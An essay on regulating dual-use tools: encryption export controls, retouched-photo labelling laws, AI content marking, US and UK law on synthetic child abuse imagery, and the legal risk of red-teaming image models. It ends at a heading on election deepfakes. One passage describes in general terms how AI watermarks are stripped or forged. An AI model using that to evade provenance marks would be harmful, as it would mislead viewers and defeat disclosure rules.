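In September 1998 the government dropped the key recovery condition and allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and customers abroad had come to expect 128 bits. A bill to abolish most of the controls had gathered 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. It was heading for a vote when the White House announced in September 1999 that it would make similar changes by regulation, which let the executive branch keep the power to reverse them.

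Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change of mind. The internet had created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write together and publish freely, had no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial products, which would have good encryption only if companies could sell it everywhere. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

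The rules of 14 January 2000 removed most restrictions based on key length. Companies could export "retail" products, those sold widely with little customisation, after a single government review that was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code on the web after notifying the Commerce Department. In July, after the European Union had freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the EU and nine other countries.

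Companies still needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments and armed forces, and exports to countries under sanctions remained restricted. Products designed to protect large communications networks did not count as retail, even if they sold widely, and national networks were the main target of American interception. Diffie and Landau thought that even requiring people to notify the government before posting code might be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

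The new rules shifted the focus of control from the encryption product to who was buying it and what it was for. This interfered much less with banks, shoppers and professors, while still covering the customers who worried the agencies most. Export controls remained a way to restrict software, and in June 2026 the government applied them to two AI models.

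## Laws that require labels on retouched photographs: Israel, France and Norway

The export controls acted on the software itself, but Israel, France and Norway left photo-editing programs alone and regulated at a much later point, by requiring labels. An advertiser in these countries may digitally slim a model's waist but must tell the public. In principle, labelling doesn't require anyone to give up a lawful use, so it looks like the least restrictive way to regulate a dual-use tool.

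All three countries wanted to reduce the pressure that images of idealised bodies put on viewers, especially girls. Israel and France also hoped to prevent eating disorders, though the scientific evidence for this was weak. *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (Gutreich, 2017), a review by the Israeli parliament's research centre, reported that researchers considered the media one of several risk factors but struggled to show that it causes the disorders.

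### What triggers the label

The Knesset passed Israel's law in March 2012, and it took effect in January 2013. An early version of the bill would have banned digital slimming in advertisements and fined offenders, but in 2010 a committee of ministers softened this to a duty to disclose, as the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. The final law requires a prominent notice, covering at least 7% of the advertisement, if anyone has edited a picture of a person to reduce their body measurements. The advertising agency must keep the original photographs. Separately, models must show a doctor's certificate that their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is at least 18.5, which is about 57 kilograms for a woman 1.75 metres tall.

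The French rule took effect on 1 October 2017. Article L2133-2 of the Public Health Code requires the words "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) to accompany any commercial photograph of a model whose silhouette has been made thinner or thicker with image-processing software (French Business Law, *Article L2133-2*, translation). The rule applies to posters, websites, the press and direct mail. It sets no minimum size for the label, but the words must be easy to read and distinct from the sales message (Lewis Silkin, *Voulez-vous retoucher moi?*, 2017). Advertisers must find out from their suppliers whether a model's silhouette has been altered. The fine is up to €37,500, or up to 30% of the cost of the advertisement if a judge so decides.

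Norway's parliament passed its law by 72 votes to 15 in June 2021 (Waite, 2021, *Norway now requires influencers to declare retouched photos on Instagram*), and it took effect in July 2022. The law covers any digital change to the shape, size or skin of a body, including the face. Under a guideline from the Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the law, removing one pimple or adding a tan, a freckle or more hair is enough to require a label, whether or not the change makes the person more attractive. The label is a standard mark covering about 7% of the picture, normally in the upper left corner. In a film, it must stay on screen throughout, even when the retouched person is out of shot.

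The Norwegian law also covers social media influencers, who must use the label when they receive money or other benefits for a post or advertise their own business. The authority can penalise advertisers and anyone who helps them publish an unlabelled picture, including editors and company managers.

| | Israel | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2013 | October 2017 | July 2022 |
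| Trigger | Digital slimming of a person | Digital slimming or thickening of a model's silhouette | Any digital change to shape, size or skin, including the face |
| Scope | Advertisements | Commercial photographs of models | Advertisements, including influencers' paid posts |
| Label | At least 7% of the area | Fixed wording, no set size | Standard mark, about 7% of the area |
| Penalty | None | Up to €37,500, or 30% of the advertisement's cost | Financial penalties set by the Consumer Authority |

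### Retouching that needs no label

All three laws apply only to advertising. A teenager who edits a holiday photo to look slimmer does not have to label it, and neither does a celebrity who isn't advertising anything. Waite reported that some Norwegian influencers wanted the rule to cover every post.

The Israeli rule is the narrowest. It requires a notice only when retouching makes the body smaller, so an agency can enlarge a model's breasts or a man's biceps without one. The French rule covers both slimming and enlarging, but only of the silhouette, so an advertiser can reshape a nose or remove every wrinkle without a label. *Amendement No 342*, by Boyer, Perrut and colleagues, had proposed a broader French rule covering any change to the bodily appearance of anyone in an advertising photograph, but the National Assembly rejected it.

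Norway closed most of these gaps, but its rule does not cover what happens before the photograph is taken, so make-up, lighting and cosmetic treatments need no label. Enlarging a model's lips requires a label if it is done by retouching, but not if it is done by surgery. The rule also exempts changes to the colour of hair, eyes and teeth, the removal of crumbs from a chin, most adjustments to brightness and contrast, and obvious parody. The designer who tries a dozen fabrics on her model needs no label in any of the three countries, as long as she changes only the dress.

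### Few inspections and no known fines

There is no public sign that anyone in the three countries has paid a fine for leaving off the label. Israel's law does not provide for fines. The first bill did and a later version allowed class actions, but the Knesset removed both before passing the law. Adi Barkan, a fashion photographer who campaigned for the law, told The Business of Fashion in 2017 that the lack of punishment was its main problem. Victims could still bring an ordinary civil claim, but the courts' administration could not tell Gutreich whether anyone had.

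No ministry would take responsibility for the Israeli law either. The Economy Ministry, which the law put in charge, told Gutreich that it had appointed nobody to enforce the law and that a rule meant to prevent illness belonged elsewhere. The Health Ministry answered that enforcement was a commercial matter, and the Labour Ministry said the issue belonged to the Economy Ministry.

Law students at a college in Herzliya looked through the catalogues and websites of dozens of clothing companies and found only one label, in small letters at the bottom of a website, which broke the 7% rule. The newspaper group Yedioth Ahronoth sampled its own papers and found none. The television regulator had received 11 complaints about seven advertisements and cleared them all after checking the models' certificates or whether anyone had used Photoshop. The lack of labels doesn't prove that companies broke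 the law, since an unlabelled picture may show a woman whom nobody has digitally slimmed. But if digital slimming was at all common and companies were following the law, the students should have found more than one label.

Rachel Adato, who proposed the law, had argued that it was valuable because it provoked public discussion. Forty-three members of the Knesset thought this was not enough, and in 2016 they introduced a bill to add fines, calling the existing law a dead letter. Gutreich noted that their bill did not assign enforcement to a ministry.

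France has the clearest fines, but there seems to be no published case of one being imposed, and no official evaluation like Gutreich's. Norway is the best test of the three because its regulator has staff, powers and a duty to act. According to the trade paper Kom24, the authority carried out two inspections in just over three years and punished nobody. The authority says the rules deter people anyway. That may be true, but showing it would take a count of retouched advertisements from before and after July 2022, and none has appeared.

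The authority (Forbrukertilsynet in Norwegian) has mostly relied on advice. In May 2023 it wrote to a cosmetic clinic about the clinic's TikTok posts, explained the retouching label and several other rules, and asked for written confirmation (Forbrukertilsynet, 2023). It has been much tougher on hidden advertising. In September, Hella (2026) reported in *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* that the authority was stepping up its search for influencers who sell their own products without saying so, and that fines could reach 25 million kroner.

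Retouching is harder to prove than hidden advertising, because an inspector can see that the influencer owns the product in the picture, but good retouching is invisible. Norway therefore reverses the burden of proof, so that an advertiser under suspicion must show that nobody altered the picture, and the guideline recommends keeping every original file. This is practical for an agency with an archive but much less so for a young influencer who works from a phone. In the law review article *Failure to Influence*, Stuart (2024) doubts that anyone can enforce such laws across social media.

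### Getty's refusal

The label had its most visible effect through Getty Images, an American agency that the French law did not directly regulate. Getty sells stock photographs to advertisers around the world. In September 2017 it emailed its contributors that, from 1 October, they could no longer submit creative pictures of models whose bodies they had reshaped to look thinner or larger. PetaPixel's *Getty Images Bans Photos Containing Photoshopped Weight* (2017) printed the text of the email.

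French law required only a two-word label beside such pictures. But Getty sells photographs long before anyone knows where they will appear, and its French customers would have had to ask about the editing history of each one. Refusing images of reshaped bodies made this unnecessary. Getty applied the ban worldwide, as Mumbrella's *Getty Images takes stand against photoshopped bodies in stock photos* reported from Australia, where no such law existed. However, the ban closely matched the kind of retouching that required a label in France. According to Pelletiere (2017), in *Getty Images bans retouched images of models' body shapes*, contributors could still change hair colour, the shape of a nose, or skin.

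Whether this was over-reach depends on the law's purpose. If France wanted only to inform viewers, the law went too far, because it led Getty to remove lawful pictures from sale in Sydney and Chicago. If France wanted fewer reshaped bodies in advertising, Getty did what the legislators had hoped. The Norwegian guideline openly states the second aim, and the French aim of stopping "dangerous" ideals of the body from taking root is similar.

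Other businesses seem to have changed little. CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, an early look at influencers, found hardly any difference after the law took effect. In Israel, the head of the Yuli modelling agency told Gutreich that clients had asked for medical certificates when the law was new, but almost none still did.

Critics also object to compulsory labels on principle. *A Matter of Size* (Law Library of Congress, 2012) quotes the American constitutional lawyer Jonathan Turley, who thought that the Israeli law restricted artistic freedom and that a similar law could not stand in the United States. American courts usually accept disclosure rules for commercial advertising more readily than Turley's view suggests, but they have been hostile to mandatory disclaimers on political videos.

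### Do the labels protect viewers?

When Israel passed its law, Cynthia Bulik, a specialist in eating disorders, said there were "no downsides" to telling girls that the pictures were unreal. Psychologists have since tested this claim, usually by showing women pictures of thin models with or without a label and measuring how they feel about their own bodies before and after.

Frey's *Do Photoshop Disclaimers Work?* describes an experiment at Flinders University in Australia that tested whether labels work better on people who already understand digital alteration. The 363 participants, all female undergraduates, read an article about photo manipulation, unrealistic body images or an unrelated topic, then looked at fashion advertisements with or without labels. Dissatisfaction rose in every group, and neither the labels nor the articles protected participants. This is discouraging, since few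 people who see a real advertisement are as well prepared as the students who had just read about photo manipulation.

Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills of York University in Canada reviewed 15 such experiments. According to the university's news site, YFile, 11 found that labels did not reduce body dissatisfaction, one found that labels increased it, and three found a medium-sized benefit. This count is crude, because a small experiment can easily miss a small benefit. Still, if labels gave strong protection, more than three of the experiments would probably have found a benefit.

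The York review compared several types of label. A generic label states only that the picture has been digitally altered, a specific label names the altered body part, and a warning states that the picture can harm the viewer's body image or health. The specific labels and the warnings, though more informative, harmed women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. Women with restrictive eating habits, another group the laws were meant to protect, ate fewer calories after seeing a model with a warning than after seeing the same model without one.

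The most favourable recent result for labels comes from *Illegally beautiful?* (Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment with 480 people. It compared an influencer's sponsored post with no label, with a vague label, and with more detailed labels that named the altered body part or described the alteration exactly. Labels lowered trust in the post. Viewers who trusted it less thought harder about its sales purpose, liked both the brand and the influencer less, and compared their own bodies with the influencer's less. This only partly conflicts with the earlier work, because people can compare themselves less with a picture without feeling better after seeing it. The drop in comparison was also estimated through a series of statistical relationships that began with trust, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups.

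Nearly all of these experiments measure feelings within minutes of a single viewing, and none can show whether years of labels would change what a teenager regards as a normal body. But they were the best available test of the legislators' theory, and the results mostly did not support it.

### How a label can fail when everyone complies

The legislators seem to have been wrong to assume that a woman who knows a picture is unreal will stop comparing herself with it. A researcher who has run some of the eye-tracking experiments explained why in The Conversation. Labels do not make women judge a picture as less realistic, and they do not reduce comparison. They can even draw a viewer's eyes to the model's body, particularly if the wording mentions thighs. Women also still expect others to judge them by the standard of beauty in the picture, whether or not it is a fake. A label may also reasonably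 lead a viewer to conclude that thinness matters a great deal, since even models need correcting.

The label also doesn't show how much a picture was edited, and viewers never see the original to compare. Under the Norwegian rule, a photograph with a pimple removed carries the same mark as one with the waist narrowed by a third. If 80 out of 100 advertisements carry the mark and only 10 of those show a reshaped body, then one in eight marked advertisements has the kind of editing that worried the legislators, and most viewers will soon stop noticing the mark. A narrower rule avoids this problem but misses edits to noses, skin and muscles.

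Supporters of the Israeli law compared its notice with the health warnings on cigarette packets, but Gutreich reports two objections. The first is that a warning stands out on a small packet, whereas an advertisement with a model in it is designed to catch the eye and so draws attention away from the notice. The second is that the notice mentions only the editing and doesn't describe the danger, as a cigarette warning does. Judging by the York review, describing the danger would not have helped.

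The experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues suggests another way a label could work. If it makes people like a brand less, companies may retouch less to avoid it. That would protect viewers by changing the pictures rather than how viewers respond to them. But it depends on advertisers expecting to be caught if they leave the label off, and in all three countries they have had little reason to expect that.

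### The same design applied to AI

Norway's Consumer Authority has concluded that the labelling duty does not cover people generated entirely by AI, according to Kom24. A company must therefore label an advertisement if it has removed a real woman's freckles, but not if the woman is AI-generated and flawless. Denmark has considered a similar law. A bill presented to the Danish parliament in October 2024 proposed labels for changes to shape, size or skin in advertisements.

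The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly. Under Article 50, providers of AI systems that generate images, sound, video or text must put a machine-readable mark on the output so that a platform or browser can detect it. Businesses and other professional users who publish a deepfake must tell viewers that AI made or altered it. The disclosure rule took effect on 2 August 2026. The marking rule took effect the same day for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

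The Act makes allowances that the retouching laws mostly lack. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the substance of the user's picture unchanged. Evidently satirical or artistic works still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work, such as a line in the caption. People who use AI privately and non-professionally have no duty to disclose anything. The marking duty applies only to systems that people can use, not to AI models on their own, which leaves a gap for anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

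China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and involve more parties. Services that generate content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with a picture) and add a visible label where the content might mislead the public. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. The measures forbid anyone to delete, alter or forge a label. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

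Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer*, reported in November for the Danish fact-checking site TjekDet that legitimate Danish companies had begun advertising with AI-generated people and invented customer stories, as foreign scammers already did. The site showed three examples to the Danish consumer council, which judged all of them misleading. It is uncertain whether Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a visible label on such pictures, because the Act defines a deepfake as resembling existing people, places or things, and an invented customer may resemble nobody. Ordinary law on misleading advertising does not depend on that definition. Britain also relies on that kind of law. It has no specific rule requiring brands to disclose an AI-generated influencer, but Lee & Thompson's *Beauty brands* (2026) warned in August that failing to do so may still count as misleading.

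### Missing marks and honest creators

Somebody who wants to deceive can usually remove a mark. Metadata is the easiest to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites strip it from uploaded pictures, often with no bad intent. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it consists of tiny changes to the picture itself, and a good one survives cropping and compression. But an attacker can add a little random noise and have another image model clean up the result, which tends to destroy the watermark and leave the picture looking almost the same. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the step that adds the watermark. Marks can also be forged, and a politician who wants to disown a genuine photograph would benefit from an AI mark on it.

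The people who remove marks from AI-generated pictures are mostly those with something to hide. Suppose that 1,000 pictures include 200 made with AI, 20 of them meant to deceive. The 180 honest ones come from services that mark their output, and the mark survives on 90% of them. The deceivers remove theirs. Viewers then see labels on 162 pictures, all of them honest, and the 20 deceptive pictures are among the 838 without labels.

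People may also trust those 838 more than they would if nothing were labelled. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, readers rated the false headlines without one as slightly more accurate than readers who saw no warnings did. This "implied truth effect" was small, and headlines are not photographs, but the same reasoning applies to a public that has learned to expect a label on every fake.

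Labels can also reduce trust in honest creators. Pfeuffer and colleagues measured this loss of trust in influencers who had disclosed their retouching, and AI labels can have a similar effect. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them.

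In spring 2024, Instagram began labeling real photographs "Made with AI" when its software found traces of AI editing tools in the files. Some photographers had used those tools only to remove a speck or a stray object. Meta, which owns Instagram, changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. The new label was less likely to suggest that a real photograph was AI-generated, but it also gave viewers less information about the picture.

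## United States law on computer-generated images of child abuse, 1996 to today

Labeling does nothing about images that should never be made, so laws on sexual images of children forbid making, sharing or possessing them. Few people object to these bans when the images are photographs of real abuse. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to images made without a real child, and American courts are still deciding how much of that extension can stand. The statutes call this material "child pornography", though judges increasingly prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM).

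The original ban was based on the harm done to the children in the images. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states punish the sale of sexual images of children even when the images were not obscene. Obscenity is a narrow class of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. A work is obscene if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court reasoned in *Ferber* that each image is a permanent record of a child's abuse, that circulating it hurts the child again, and that sales pay for more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let Ohio punish people for keeping such images at home, to eliminate the market for them.

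### Three categories in the 1996 Act

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 kept the ban on images of actual minors and added three categories, each with a different trigger.

The "appears to be" category covered any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It applied whether the picture showed a real child, an adult who looked young, or no real person.

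The "conveys the impression" category covered material that somebody had advertised, described or distributed in a way that suggested it showed a minor in a sexual scene. A film with no such scene could become illegal because of its title or trailer, and it stayed illegal even for later owners who had never seen the advertisement.

The category for altered pictures covered images created or changed so that an identifiable child appeared to be taking part in sexually explicit conduct. Making such images, then called computer morphing, required a photograph of a real child and some skill. Nudification tools now produce them without requiring that skill.

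A first offence under any of the three could bring up to 15 years in prison.

### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the first two categories as overbroad. The challengers were a trade association for the adult film industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer of erotic pictures. They argued that the law made people afraid to produce lawful work.

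Congress had not limited the Act to obscene material, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. Justice Kennedy reasoned that *Ferber* was about children exploited in production, and that a wholly computer-generated picture records no crime and exploits no child in its making.

The Act also applied to otherwise lawful films. Adults often play teenagers, and Kennedy mentioned *Traffic*, *American Beauty* and *Romeo and Juliet* as stories that touch on teenage sexuality. A single explicit scene could have exposed a distributor to prosecution, whereas obscenity law requires a court to consider the whole work. People charged with distributing a film could defend themselves by proving that every performer was an adult. Kennedy thought it wrong to make speakers prove that their speech was lawful, and the defence did not help people charged only with possession, or anyone whose picture had no performers.

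The government's remaining arguments concerned indirect harms. It argued that abusers could use synthetic images to seduce children, but Kennedy answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because it may reach a child. The government also argued that the images encourage abusers to act, but he found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.

The government's other two arguments depended on synthetic and real images becoming indistinguishable. It said that if buyers could not tell them apart, trade in synthetic images would sustain the market for real ones. Kennedy found this implausible, because few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a computer could supply an identical picture. The government also warned that prosecutors would be unable to prove that a real photograph was real. Kennedy replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech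 to suppress unlawful speech.

Two justices who agreed with parts of the result took the warning about proof more seriously. Justice Thomas noted that defendants had claimed their images were computer-generated, but the government had not shown that this defense had ever worked. He thought a narrow ban on some lawful images might be justified if technology made the defense succeed. Justice O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-made images that were virtually indistinguishable from real ones, but struck down the part that covered adult actors.

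The category for altered pictures survived because nobody had challenged it. Kennedy remarked that these pictures can hurt a real child, which makes them more like the material in *Ferber*.

### The rewrite of 2003

Congress replied with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which took three routes around the ruling.

In one change, close to O'Connor's suggestion, Congress replaced "appears to be" with a category for computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary person would take the picture to be of an actual child. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that no actual minor was involved, so the defendant still bears the burden that troubled Kennedy. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this category.

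Congress also turned to obscenity law, which was less open to constitutional challenge because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. A new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers obscene depictions of minors "of any kind", including drawings, and prosecutors need not show that the minor exists. Congress added a second branch for certain graphic images that lack serious value, without requiring the other parts of the obscenity test. A federal judge in Iowa held that branch unconstitutional in 2008, in the prosecution of Christopher Handley, a collector of Japanese comics. Handley pleaded guilty the next year under the obscenity branch and other obscenity law, and received six months in prison.

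Finally, the Act made it a crime to advertise, promote, distribute or solicit material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make somebody else believe, that it shows an actual minor or is obscene. This provision resembles the old "conveys the impression" category, but it punishes only the person who makes or seeks the offer, not somebody who later owns the film.

The Supreme Court upheld the offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008) by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions, even if the seller has nothing to sell, just as a person can be guilty of offering drugs that turn out to be baking powder. The provision still allowed people to offer synthetic pictures honestly described as synthetic, unless the pictures were obscene. Justice Souter, dissenting, thought that prosecutors could now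 use the offer to punish trade in pictures that *Ashcroft* protected. That worry has some force, since a seller of realistic images has a strong reason to let buyers believe they are real. But a seller who does so is lying about the fact that makes the material illegal, and a film distributor is unlikely to do that by accident.

### Synthetic pictures and altered pictures of real children

The Supreme Court has not ruled on altered pictures of real children. Most federal appeals courts that have considered them treat them as unprotected speech, because the child suffers when people see them. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in 2014 but still upheld the law. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that faked pornographic images of teenage girls have no First Amendment protection, although some wholly synthetic images do.

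| Kind of image | Distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an actual child | Crime | Crime |
| Altered picture of an identifiable child | Crime, upheld by appeals courts | Crime, upheld by appeals courts |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Crime | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Wholly synthetic, not obscene | Protected under *Ashcroft*, though the "indistinguishable" category is untested | Protected, with the same doubt |

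*Ashcroft* therefore does not protect a schoolboy who makes a fake nude image of a fifteen-year-old classmate. However, the federal definition requires sexually explicit conduct, and prosecutors may have to argue that a plain nude qualifies. These laws do not apply if the classmate is 18.

### The Anderegg prosecution

Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, is the defendant in the leading case on wholly synthetic images. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor, and investigators traced the account to him. The government alleges that he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components to it and produced hundreds of illegal images. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a minor.

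His case is unusual because no real child appears in the images. Most other federal cases over AI images have involved altered pictures of actual children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene films at home. On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit unanimously agreed in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, an opinion by Judge Lee (2026).

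The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. It said Anderegg had used interstate commerce, since his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software. Lee answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscenity about adults. Lee found that the decision had depended on the material being inside a home.

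The remaining question was whether *Osborne*, which lets states punish home possession of abuse images of real children, should also apply to synthetic images. The government argued that abusers use synthetic images to groom children, that viewing them normalises abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real images, and that realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but Lee wrote that the government had only repeated its old arguments.

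The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure cannot show that the images caused the conduct, and a 2012 commission report had concluded that most research did not support a causal link.

The ruling binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it protects very little. A person there may have a right to keep an obscene image at home, but may still be charged with producing it, as Anderegg is, or with receiving it if he downloaded it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images and held that it did not matter that the children were fictional.

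Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. In November, Calvert (2026) made a similar plea in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The government had until 23 November to ask the Court to hear the case, unless it won an extension or first sought a rehearing.

### The old warning and today's image models

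The government's prediction about the technology has come true. Lee described current synthetic images as virtually indistinguishable from real ones, and Anderegg allegedly made his images with free software on a laptop. It is less clear that the consequences the government predicted have followed.

The origin of the images was easy to prove in Anderegg's case. The government conceded that no actual child appeared in the charged images, and he had explained in messages to the minor how he typed descriptions into Stable Diffusion. Police can get this kind of evidence when they seize the maker's computer, but may not have it when they find a file that has been shared many times. An offender can also try to make a photograph of real abuse look computer-generated.

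The heavier burden falls on investigators, who may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives American platforms' reports, got about 36.2 million in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024), Pfefferkorn predicted that platforms would report every suspicious image and leave the authorities to sort real from synthetic. She and her Stanford colleagues later found that platforms did not systematically try to tell the two apart. This burden on investigators was not the main difficulty in 2002, and Kennedy's answer about acquittals does not really address it.

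There is also no sign that fakes are driving real images from the market, as Kennedy suggested they would if they were good enough. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, saw its reports of AI-related images double in a year. Those reports reflect what people find online, though, and are a poor measure of how much new abuse takes place.

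Lee raised an argument that the government had not used. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for synthetic images creates demand for such training material, making them may harm children after all, and *Osborne* becomes relevant. This argument is serious when applied to people who collect abuse images to train a specialised model. It is weaker for a general model trained on billions of pictures, where the developer may not have known that the images were there and no one was paid to produce them.

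These changes make a stronger case for a narrow ban on images that pass for photographs than for the 1996 wording. Congress passed a similar ban in 2003. But Kennedy's rule against suppressing lawful speech to reach unlawful speech did not depend on the state of the technology. To uphold such a ban, the Supreme Court would have to qualify that rule, as Thomas was prepared to do.

### Testing a model can be a crime

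A model's developers and child-protection groups have the best reason to know whether it can produce these images. The usual way to find out is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix the weakness, but here a successful test produces the forbidden image.

American law has no general exception for such a tester. If the output resembles an identifiable child, it may be child pornography, and if it is obscene, making it may be a crime under section 1466A. A wholly synthetic image that is not obscene may be lawful, but the tester cannot know in advance which kind the model will produce. *Stanley* protects only possession at home, so it does not cover a company's office. Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it covers only possession, and a serious test involves thousands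 of requests.

A good motive does not protect someone from liability for making abuse images of real children. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and expert witness, turned stock photographs of two real children into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fake ones. The children's families sued, and in 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld damages of $300,000. The judges thought he could have made the same point by combining two innocent pictures into another innocent picture. That alternative would not work for a safety tester, who needs to find out whether a model will produce illegal images.

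Pfefferkorn has done the main legal work on this problem. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) drew partly on interviews with staff at technology platforms and found that legal risk was holding back tests at the companies that build mainstream models. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, she argued in the New York Times that current law does not adequately separate well-meaning testers from malicious users (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*).

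She wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a provision that protects people from liability if they take specified steps. Her precedent is the Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. A later administration can withdraw that charging policy, so a statute would give testers firmer protection.

This is better evidence of a chilling effect than most, because the law does cover the conduct, which makes the fear reasonable, and the people most affected do not want the images to circulate. Still, nobody has counted the tests that companies abandoned, and a company has an interest in blaming the law for tests it did not want to pay for. The chilling effect also does not excuse every failure, since a developer can lawfully check whether its filter blocks a written request, provided that the model never generates an image.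 But the developer cannot safely learn what the model would generate if the filter let the request through.

An offender could exploit a safe harbour for testers by claiming to be one, so a workable version would probably need registration, secure storage, prompt deletion and limits on which staff see the images. A large company could meet those conditions much more easily than a volunteer who maintains an open-weight model.

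### Britain's authorised testers

British law gave testers even more reason to worry because it forbids making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, meaning images that appear to be photographs, whether or not the child exists, and Britain has no equivalent of *Ashcroft*. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) accepted that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk, and that developers could not verify whether their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation made the same complaint when it welcomed the government's plan (IWF, 2025).

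The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. Testers may check whether a tool was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool can be used to create it. The defence can cover many offences, including those on extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. An earlier draft covered only the investigation of child abuse image generators, but the government widened it in November 2025.

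Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the rules. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the choice of individual testers. The provisions do not require companies to test.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because of that wording, the offence should not cover a general image generator that somebody else misuses. The offence also makes the testing defence more necessary, because a child-protection group that obtains such a tool to study it would possess an illegal object. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

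Britain has in effect chosen a licence, whereas Pfefferkorn proposes a general safe harbour. A licence is harder for an offender to exploit, but it leaves unlicensed researchers in the same legal position as before, and the Act sets ministers no deadline for deciding an application. Judge Fletcher objected to a similar omission in the American encryption rules. The European Union's ban on nudification systems exempts people acting lawfully, which helps a tester only if some other law makes the test lawful.

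The power to create the British defence came into force on 29 June 2026. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under it yet, so a developer in London who runs the test today has no defence.

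## State laws against election deepfakes: Texas, California, Minnesota and Hawaii

American courts let the state punish fake sexual pictures of a real child because the pictures harm the child. A fake video of a candidate may also harm a real person, but it is usually political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than any other kind. State legislatures have nevertheless spent seven years trying to punish deceptive videos of politicians without punishing satire. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) counts 31 states with such laws. Federal judges have barred Hawaii from enforcing its law, and have barred California and Montana from enforcing theirs against the people who sued.

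### The statutes of 2019

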